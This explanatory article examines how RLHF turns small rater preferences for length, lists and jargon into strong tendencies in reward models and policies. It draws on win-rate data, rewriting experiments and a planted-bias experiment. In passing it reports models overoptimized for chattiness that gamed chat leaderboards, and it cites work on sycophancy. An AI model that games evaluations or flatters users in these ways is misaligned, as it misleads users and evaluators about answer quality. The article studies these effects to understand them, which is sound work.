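# How policy optimization amplifies small stylistic biases in preference labels

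## How preference labels shape a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to estimate what raters like, then adjust the model to produce more of it. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and much of a chatbot's recognizable manner, such as the warm tone and tidy lists, comes from this part of training.

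Raters judge style as well as content. For example, they may pick the longer of two equally good answers slightly more than half the time. Such a preference gives the labels a style tilt, which is a systematic bias toward a surface feature, such as length, formatting or confident wording, when the answers are otherwise equally good. Training can turn a tilt of a few percentage points in the labels into a feature of nearly every answer the finished model gives.

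### From two answers to a score

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives its three steps and the rough amount of data for each. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model that has learned to predict the next word of web text and train it on about 10,000 example answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Next, raters compare answers to roughly 33,000 prompts, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses about 31,000 prompts to shift the language model toward answers that score well.

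The policy is the language model in that last step, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The base policy is the model before it is optimized against the reward, usually the SFT model.

Developers collect comparisons instead of asking raters to write ideal answers mostly because comparing is easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, adds that politeness and tone have no single correct response for a model to imitate. Its running example, which shows how little a label records, comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", a former president. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, remarks that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred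 GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right, but it was also more than fifteen times as long and much more polite, and the label doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

Preference labels can also omit how strongly a rater preferred an answer. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, then reduced the mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. A win also doesn't mean that the answer was correct, because raters may be choosing the less bad of two wrong answers.

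To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their scores. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. A score difference of 0.2 gives a win rate of $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.55$, or 55%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions.

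The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the formula, which means raising the winner's score relative to the loser's. Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

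In the simplest case, raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one with bullet points and one without, and pick the bulleted one 55% of the time. The weight on bullet points that best fits these labels is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. This extra score for a style feature, with quality held equal, is called the reward gap, written δ. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly will have this gap, so the gap is not an error under the model's training objective.

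The formula also doesn't show how much raters disagree with each other. A 55% win rate for bullet points can mean that every rater chooses them slightly more often than not, or that 55% of raters always choose them and 45% never do. Standard Bradley-Terry training assumes that all raters share one scale of preferences, so it assigns δ = 0.2 in both cases. In the second case, a model that always writes bullet points gives 45% of the raters a format they never want.

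### From a score to a policy

Maximizing the score alone tends to go badly. The reward model has seen only a sample of answers, and a policy that chases its score will drift toward unusual text where the score is unreliable. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual objective is expected reward minus β times KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

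Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, π is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. To calculate it, we draw answers from π, divide each answer's probability under π by its probability under $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

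Suppose the base policy writes bullet points in half of its answers, and a new policy always writes them but is otherwise the same. Every answer the new policy gives is twice as likely as before, so the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Raising the share of correct answers from half to all in the same way would produce the same penalty, because the penalty depends on how the probabilities change and not on what the answers contain.

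The weight β is the penalty per nat. A smaller β means stronger optimization, because the policy can move further for the same gain in reward. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β means stronger optimization.) In the objective's exact solution, each answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward divided by β, so a small δ can have a large effect.

The simplest way to optimize for the reward is best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no further training. The base policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. A larger *n* selects more strongly for high reward.

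Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes answers that score higher than expected more probable, while limiting the size of each update. PPO takes a lot of compute because it needs fresh answers throughout training and another component to estimate the expected reward.

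Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the labeled pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution just mentioned to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy can still learn any stylistic bias in the pairs.

### Where human labels enter training in 2026

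Training a leading model now takes many more stages than InstructGPT's three, and human raters supply only part of the feedback. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, another language model compares the responses in place of human raters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the AI's judgments, as a prominent example. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* doesn't use preferences on tasks where a program can check the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code.

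Checkable rewards have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, but Liu and colleagues observe that they do not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style. For tasks without an automatic check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) says the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, its developers combined checkable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general use.

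Commercial systems still use human labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in the model's post-training set, and Google (2026) lists it again in a July summary of Gemini's training data. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune a model on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. Outsiders do not know how much of the feedback at the leading laboratories is human and how much is AI-written. According to Lambert, companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

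Replacing human raters with an AI judge would not obviously reduce stylistic bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are the reverse. An AI judge with a mild but consistent preference for lists would pick the list almost every time the answers were otherwise equal, so its labels would favor lists much more strongly than those of human raters who disagree with one another.

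### What counts as amplification

To say that training amplified a bias is to compare measurements, and for a style feature there are three to take:

- **The tilt in the labels.** Among pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it, with quality equal, how often do raters pick the answer that has it?
- **The reward model's reliance on the feature.** How large is δ? Where researchers cannot hold quality fixed, they often report the correlation between score and feature instead.
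- **The change in the policy.** How often, or how strongly, does the optimized policy show the feature compared with the base policy?

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the labels and the reward model on the same scale. Suppose raters pick bulleted answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 in log-odds. If the reward model's δ is also 0.2, it matches the raters' bias. If δ is 0.6, the reward model predicts that bulleted answers win 65% of the time, so it has tripled the bias in log-odds before policy optimization begins. Policy optimization can also amplify the bias when δ is exactly 0.2, for example by raising the share of answers with bullet points from 50% to 95%. A researcher who looked only at the labels and the finished model could not tell which stage was responsible.

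Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, compare policies by taking any numerical property of an answer and subtracting its average under the base policy from its average under the optimized policy. The property can be yes-or-no, such as whether the answer contains a list, or a matter of degree, such as its length up to some maximum. They study sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false belief, but this part of the mathematics does not depend on the subject. According to the paper, only comparisons between an answer with the feature and an answer without it can create a reward gap between the two groups, so a rater's choice between two bulleted answers does not affect whether bullets as such earn a higher score.

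On one account, optimization strengthens a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise and applies it to shifts in the raters' state. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer in a pair had won, how closely reward scores tracked length, and how long the answers were before and after PPO.

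### When a preference for style is legitimate

An increase in length is not in itself evidence that something went wrong, since a longer answer may contain more information. Singhal and colleagues, who are largely critical of what RLHF does to length, grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize for this reason. Lambert goes further and devotes an appendix of his book to the charge that RLHF is "just style". Presentation affects whether a reader takes the information in. In one of his examples, a person is panicking about a talk the next day. A curt reply tells them to practice and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through and some rest. A rater who prefers the warmer reply is not making a mistake, and a model trained on that preference learns something useful.

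The preference becomes a bias when the feature is rewarded even where it doesn't help the reader. For example, a padded response can win a comparison by stating the same facts in twice as many words. A preference that suits some prompts can spread to all of them, so that a question about a capital city is answered with a list under a heading. Raters and users may also want different things. A paid rater working through a queue of comparisons reads under different conditions from someone who needs the answer, and Lambert lists as an open question whether labels from professional raters carry over to the people who will use the model.

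Raters who mildly prefer 200 words to 150 may not want 600, but a reward model that scores length as a plus has no built-in point at which to stop. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Lambert describes models from 2023 and 2024 that were overoptimized for "chattiness", meaning long answers with heavy formatting. They made large gains on automatic chat leaderboards without proportionate gains on evaluations that were harder to game. Alibaba's Qwen team reported a related trade-off from its own training, where DPO improved human preference evaluation results but worsened benchmark results.

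Telling bias from legitimate preference is hard in practice because it requires comparing equally good answers, and judging them equal takes a measure of quality that does not itself reward the feature in question. Many studies use a language model as the judge. If that judge also rewards length, it will rate a padded answer as better, and the bias will look like a legitimate preference. Singhal and colleagues give this warning about their own simulated raters and therefore put more weight on their other measurements.

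## How strongly raters favor length and formatting

A quick way to check a preference dataset for length bias is to guess that the longer answer won every comparison and count how often the guess is right. If length were unrelated to winning, the guess would be right half the time. Singhal and colleagues tried this on three popular datasets, and the guess was right more than half the time on all of them.

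On WebGPT, a set of about 20,000 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. The longer answer won more often on the other two datasets, Stack and RLCD, but neither contains ordinary rater judgments. Stack's answers come from technical question-and-answer sites, and the one with more upvotes counts as the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions; for example, one set might include a request to be unhelpful. The preference label comes from those instructions, not from a rater. The longer answer still won 63.1% of the RLCD pairs, so a length imbalance can enter a dataset without any rater preferring length.

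Votes from ordinary users show a similar pattern. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues analyzed about 50,000 of these votes in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024). Winning replies averaged 192 words, 20% longer than the losing average of 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning replies and 15.8% of losing ones.

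For formatting, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection behind many of the best open reward models. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The paper describes these as human choices, but most of them are not. According to the breakdown that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give in *Skywork-Reward*, an existing reward model called ArmoRM picked the winner in about 73% of the collection's 82,000 pairs, and GPT-4 did so in another 10%. The breakdown credits humans with the remaining 17%. In nearly half of those, the developers set the winner by rule, preferring a refusal if the prompt was harmful and a real answer if it was benign. Only about 9% of the pairs rest on people's ratings of how helpful each answer was. (Bharadwaj and colleagues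 sampled version 0.2 of the collection, so the shares may differ slightly.)

| Dataset | What decided the winner | Feature | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | Longer | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Stack | Upvotes | Longer | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCD | Instructions given to the model | Longer | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| Skywork sample | Mostly a reward model | List | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Skywork sample | Mostly a reward model | Jargon | 54.4% | 0.18 |

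The last column converts the win rates to the Bradley-Terry scale. If the two answers in each pair were equally good, these numbers would equal the reward gap δ of a well-fitted reward model, but in real data the answers usually differ in quality.

### Separating style from quality

In *JudgmentBench*, people compared answers whose quality the researchers had varied. About 66% of the raters' advantage over chance in picking the better answer was associated with length. The researchers declined to call this a bias because the better answers may also have been longer. A raw win rate doesn't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality either, even with more pairs of the same kind.

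Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length on raters' choices. They had GPT-4o answer a question, lengthen its answer while changing nothing else, and then shorten the lengthened version again. Raters compared the two rewrites, so that any awkwardness from rewriting would affect both. They did the same for lists and jargon, with 100 pairs per feature and three raters per pair.

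People chose the lengthened answer only 33.7% of the time and the jargon-heavy one 20.9% of the time, but they picked the version with lists about as often as reward models did, close to 90% of the time. This suggests that human raters like formatting for its own sake, but that much of their apparent preference for length comes from what longer answers usually contain.

The length result is based on only 89 of the 100 pairs, because the researchers dropped ties and split votes, and its margin of error is about ten points either way. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of padding than raters who only pick an answer. The rewriting doesn't isolate length perfectly either. In the paper's sample pair, the longer version of a short sentence about the benefits of exercise adds new information, including 30 minutes of daily jogging or cycling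 and a drop in cortisol. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers a way to reconcile the two kinds of result. It found that raters' scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves.

Zhang and colleagues instead removed a feature, such as bold text, from answers that already had it, which gave them 200 nearly identical pairs per feature. They tested AI systems, not people, but their results help to interpret the 65.5% figure from Skywork. ArmoRM, which labeled most of that collection, chose the version with a list 50.5% of the time, so it showed no preference for lists as such. Half of the Skywork pairs it labeled are math problems, where better solutions may tend to include a list of steps. The Skywork figure is therefore probably a poor guide to anyone's preference for lists.

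### AI judges as labelers

GPT-4 favored formatting much more strongly on the same stripped pairs. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%. Labels from a judge with these preferences would have a far larger bias than any in the table above.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared human annotators with twelve language models on the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Averaged over five criteria, people favored the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the models 64.9%. Ties on safety and truthfulness pull both averages toward 50%. On overall quality, the criterion closest to an ordinary preference label, the figures were 67.8% for people and 71.0% for the models.

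Ten of the twelve models favored longer answers more than people did. In judgments of overall quality, the gap disappeared when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, and it reached nine points when one was at least twice as long. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that when a model picked a winner in a pair the human annotator had called a tie, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This comparison controls for quality better than a raw win rate does, although only one person labeled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

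AI judges don't always favor length more than people do. In the Hindi part of the same benchmark, people favored longer answers 77.0% of the time and the models 74.2%. *PARIKSHA* (2024), another multilingual comparison, also found humans slightly more biased toward length than AI judges. It is unclear how a judge's size affects this bias. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the small model Llama3-8B preferred answers lengthened by copying and pasting far more often than Llama3-70B or GPT-4 did. But in PRIMEAPE, the smallest judges favored length about as much as people did. This may partly be because these judges often chose whichever answer came first, which makes any other preference harder to detect.

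The instructions given to raters also seem to affect how strongly they favor length. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 gives an overall verdict, winning answers were 36% longer than losing ones. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, they were 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these qualities separately kept GPT-4 focused on content. However, the two datasets contain different answers, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference.

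Polling several AI judges doesn't remove the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Among the five best judges in PRIMEAPE, when one disagreed with the human label, another disagreed on the same comparison 69% of the time. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

### Random error and shared tilt

Human labels are often inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each person had a settled preference and each judgment had the same independent chance of matching it, that chance would be about 80%, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

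Errors of this kind do limited damage. Suppose that the true win rate of some feature is *p* and that each label lands on the wrong side with probability ε, regardless of what the answers look like. The observed win rate is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With ε = 0.2, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. The error pulls every win rate toward 50%, whether for accuracy or bullet points, and doesn't favor one style over another. Developers can compensate for the weaker signal by collecting more labels.

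Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, 100 labels are too few to distinguish this from a coin flip, because the margin of error is about ten points. With 10,000 labels the margin is one point, and a reward model can learn the bias reliably. Having several raters vote on each pair strengthens the bias, because voting reduces individual errors but not a preference the raters share. If three independent raters each favor the longer answer 55% of the time, the majority will favor it 57% of the time. With 101 raters, this rises to about 84%.

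Checks of rater agreement can miss a bias that raters share. Two raters who each independently pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time will agree on about half of such pairs. If they each pick it 90% of the time, they will agree on 82%, so a developer who screens for agreement would judge the more biased raters to be more reliable.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe another problem that consistency tests miss. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "thorough", and both will pass any test of consistency. The paper also questions whether inconsistency is as harmless as the formula above assumes. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent ones, and removing the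 least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concern harm rather than style, but they show that raters' errors can be skewed in one direction.

### Rushed and tired raters

Much labeling is paid by the piece, and it seems plausible that a hurried rater judges by what is visible at a glance. The paper *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

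Mouse tracking confirms that raters skip text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) blurred the answers in 1,000 pairs so that raters had to move the cursor over words to read them. The 300 participants, who earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, often decided before reaching the end. They skipped mostly the later parts of answers, and more of the answer they rejected than of the one they chose. Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much as raters who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). The researchers take this to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily lower label quality, but the study can't distinguish this from the possibility that skimmers agree because they respond to the same surface cues.

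There is little direct evidence that work pressure strengthens raters' preference for length and formatting. A proper test would randomly assign raters to different deadlines, pay schemes or shift lengths and compare how often each group chose padded or heavily formatted answers. No such experiment on preference labels appears to have been published, though research on crowdsourcing or hurried judgment may include similar experiments.

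Indirect evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes raters favor length and formatting more. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters generally took longer to score an answer's substance than its presentation, so a tight deadline would probably reduce the time spent on substance first. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), participants who spent less time gave more consistent ratings, but consistent ratings can still be biased, as when a rater always picks the longer answer. The researchers proposed testing a strict deadline but did not do so.

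Existing timing data can't replace an experiment, because long answers take longer to read. In *ResponseRank* (2025), the typical rater's response time correlated with text length at 0.47. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how the length of an AI answer affects people's ability to spot errors, but could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time or fatigue. Good pay and ample time don't guarantee neutral labels. The PRIMEAPE annotators earned $25 an hour and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, and they still favored longer answers, whether for their content or their length.

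*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, explains how working conditions could give raters a shared bias even if they never influence each other. It treats the win rate in a dataset as an average over the states raters were in when they judged. If, for illustration, rested raters picked the longer answer 52% of the time and exhausted ones 62%, a dataset with equal numbers of labels from each would show 57%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not change that. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no results. Its main concern is distress, which it suggests might lead raters to reward emotionally validating answers, but most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. Outsiders would also struggle to run the full test, because public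 preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely record a rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks.

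## How reward models exaggerate a weak preference

A reward model can give a style feature more weight than the raters did, because some features of an answer are much easier to learn than others. Length is easy to detect in any text, and a bulleted list looks much the same whatever its subject. Quality is harder to learn because the model has to recognize whether a claim about magnets or tax law is true, and often it can't. If better answers also tend to be longer, training gives length some of the weight that belongs to quality.

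### How length gets credit for quality

Suppose that raters don't care about length at all. One answer in each pair is better, and they pick it 80% of the time. The better answer is also the longer one in 60% of pairs. The share of comparisons that the longer answer wins is then

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56.$$

If a reward model always recognized the better answer, length wouldn't help it predict the labels, so its reward gap δ for length would be zero. If it couldn't judge quality at all, the best-fitting gap would be δ = ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, even though no rater has any preference for length. If it recognized the better answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to length, the best-fitting gap would still be about 0.11.

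Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 56% more precise. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for DPO, which fits pairs with the same logistic formula as a reward model. The proof covers a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because it predicts the winner directly, or because it accompanies something that raters do value. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) notes that collecting more pairs from the same population removes neither cause, since both depend on that population.

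The labels may not show which of these is happening. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample. Researchers call reliance on surface cues *shortcut learning*, and *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the usual shortcuts in reward models.

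### What reward models learned from real labels

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter language model. They generated eight answers to each prompt and calculated how closely the reward scores tracked length. Because the eight answers share a prompt, the result can't simply be due to some questions needing longer answers.

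| Dataset | Longer answer won | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no linear relationship, and 1 means that one rises in exact proportion to the other. WebGPT's labels have the smallest tilt toward longer answers, but its correlation is the largest. Its reward model was also the least accurate, only about six points better than always guessing that the longer answer won. This would be expected if length dominates when a reward model can learn little else. But three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and RLCD fits poorly because its reward model was the most accurate and still tracked length closely.

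The correlation doesn't measure δ. A reward model that gave a small bonus for length and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1, even if the bonus matched the raters' preference exactly. A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for about half the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt (0.72² ≈ 0.52), but it doesn't show whether the differences in score are larger than the labels justify.

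To find out how reward models come to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over five passes through the data. On every pass after the first, they recorded how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected answer's. They called the average of these differences the model's confidence, and for most pairs it stayed near zero. They then grouped the pairs by confidence and counted how often the preferred answer was longer in each group. The further the model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one, the more often the preferred answer was longer. When the model scored the rejected answer well above the preferred one, the rejected answer was nearly always longer, even though the model had been trained on the correct label several times.

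The researchers conclude that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the winner. In one test, they removed the pairs with near-zero confidence and retrained, and the remaining pairs showed the same overall pattern.

Near-zero confidence is sometimes correct, however, because a reward model should give similar scores to two answers that are equally good or that raters disagree about. Some of the pairs that seem uninformative may be close calls. The confident mistakes are better evidence because they show what the reward model was relying on when it was wrong.

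Singhal and colleagues also removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than a coin flip. The reward model had apparently learned little from those labels apart from length, although it also had fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels can't fully explain the correlation there. Perhaps the longer answers also had more of the other qualities that made answers win.

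A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate, and the researchers don't report how closely its scores tracked length. Reward models can also give shorter answers higher scores. For one that the researchers trained on judgments of harmlessness, the correlation between score and length was about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless.

### A small gap can decide every close comparison

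Raters are inconsistent, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Suppose raters pick the bulleted version of otherwise identical answers 55% of the time, and the reward model learns exactly the right score gap, δ = 0.2. The bulleted version then scores higher in every such pair. A researcher who counts which version scores higher will report that the reward model favors bullets 100% of the time, although its score gap matches the raters' preference.

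Much of the evidence on reward models consists of counts like this. A count of 90% means that the reward model scores the same kind of answer higher in nearly every pair, but it doesn't show how much higher. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because optimization responds to the size of the scores.

The bias a reward model learns may be barely visible in its training data. In a collection of 700,000 preference pairs examined by Zhang and colleagues, exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of winning answers and 15.9% of losing ones. The researchers tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on this collection, on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the exclamation marks. It gave the version with exclamation marks the higher score only 28.5% of the time. Few developers would have noticed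 the half-point difference in the training data, though it is not a clean measure of the raters' taste because those answers also differed in many other ways.

### Planting a bias

Zhang and colleagues also added a known formatting bias to preference data. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored one answer clearly above the other, and deleted the samples that contained the formatting they wanted to study. Then they added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred answer had bold text or a list. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in formatting.

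| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Adding 0.7% of list-favoring pairs raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and the same share of bold-favoring pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The paper doesn't give the number of planted pairs. If the percentages refer to the original 71,600, then 0.7% is about 500 pairs and 0.14% is about 100. On that reading, the first 100 list pairs raised the preference by 20 points, and the next 900 added only 8. (Policies trained with some of these reward models went on to use more bold text and lists.)

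The planted pairs were few, but the preference in them was strong. The version with the formatting won every time, and the researchers had deleted the pairs that might have contradicted it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite δ fits such labels perfectly, because a larger gap always fits them a little better. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can be strong even if very few pairs in the dataset bear on it, because pairs in which neither answer has a list do nothing to correct a preference for lists. It doesn't show a reward model turning a 55% preference into a 78% one.

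This matters for features that are rare in ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of responses contain bold text, so a few hundred consistent labels could determine how a reward model treats it. But ordinary labels would probably teach the preference more slowly, because real pairs usually differ in many ways at once, whereas the planted answers differed only in formatting.

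The paper also takes the 57.5% in the first row as a sign that a preference for bold text persists when the training pairs contain none. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven points, so this figure is barely distinguishable from 50%. If the preference is real, it may come from the underlying language model, which had already learned to write with heavy formatting.

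### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to people and to four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection. For each feature, they counted how often people and the models each preferred the version with more of it, which they call the skew.

| Feature | Won in the training labels | Scored higher by reward models | Chosen by people |
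|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 65.5% | 89.5% | About 90% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | No win rate reported | 60.1% | 33.7% |

The study also covered vagueness and sycophancy. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. According to the paper, the features are nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but the more important difference is that, on average, people slightly avoided these features while the reward models favored them.

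One would expect the change of sign if reward models had attributed the effect of quality to style. When the rewriting held the substance roughly fixed, people tended to reject padding and jargon, but a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality still rewards length when the quality is missing.

People strongly favor some features and strongly disfavor others, and these reactions partly cancel out in the average. If all the pairs for a feature differ by the same amount, a choice rate of *p* corresponds to a correlation of 2*p* − 1. By that formula, the correlation for people would be about +0.8 for lists and −0.6 for jargon.

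These results don't directly show that the reward models exaggerated their training labels, because the people in the study didn't label the Skywork data. Another reward model labeled most of it. Compared with those labels, the reward models favored lists more (89.5% against 65.5%) but jargon less (47.5% against 54.4%). Some of the increase for lists may come from counting only which response scored higher, since even a small difference can decide a close pair. Length is stronger evidence of exaggeration, because the paper found that it had about the same correlation with winning in the training labels as in people's choices on the rewritten pairs. The reward models' higher correlation therefore doesn't simply copy the labels.

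With about 100 pairs per feature, the 26-point gap between people and reward models on length is too large to be chance. The evidence that the reward models favored length at all is weaker, because 60.1% is only just outside the margin of error around 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report a miscalibration rate, which is how often a reward model contradicted the majority of the three people who judged a pair. The rate averaged 39.4%, ranging from about 15% for lists to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Zero is not a realistic target, because people also disagreed with each other. On length, an average of 72% of the raters sided with the majority. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, since at least two always agree. The majority's choice on any single length pair is therefore weak evidence of what people prefer, and the overall choice rates are more reliable.

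The rewriting may also have affected the results. The researchers told GPT-4o to add jargon by writing for a technically proficient audience, but the questions were single sentences from ordinary chatbot users and the raters were online workers. Specialists might have minded the jargon less. To make a vague answer concrete, GPT-4o expanded on one of its points, so the two versions differed in content as well as style. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise in language processing. They also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is nearly the only difference between two answers.

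### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models seem to depend less on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They generated 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and calculated the correlation between score and length within each prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.17 and averaged 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

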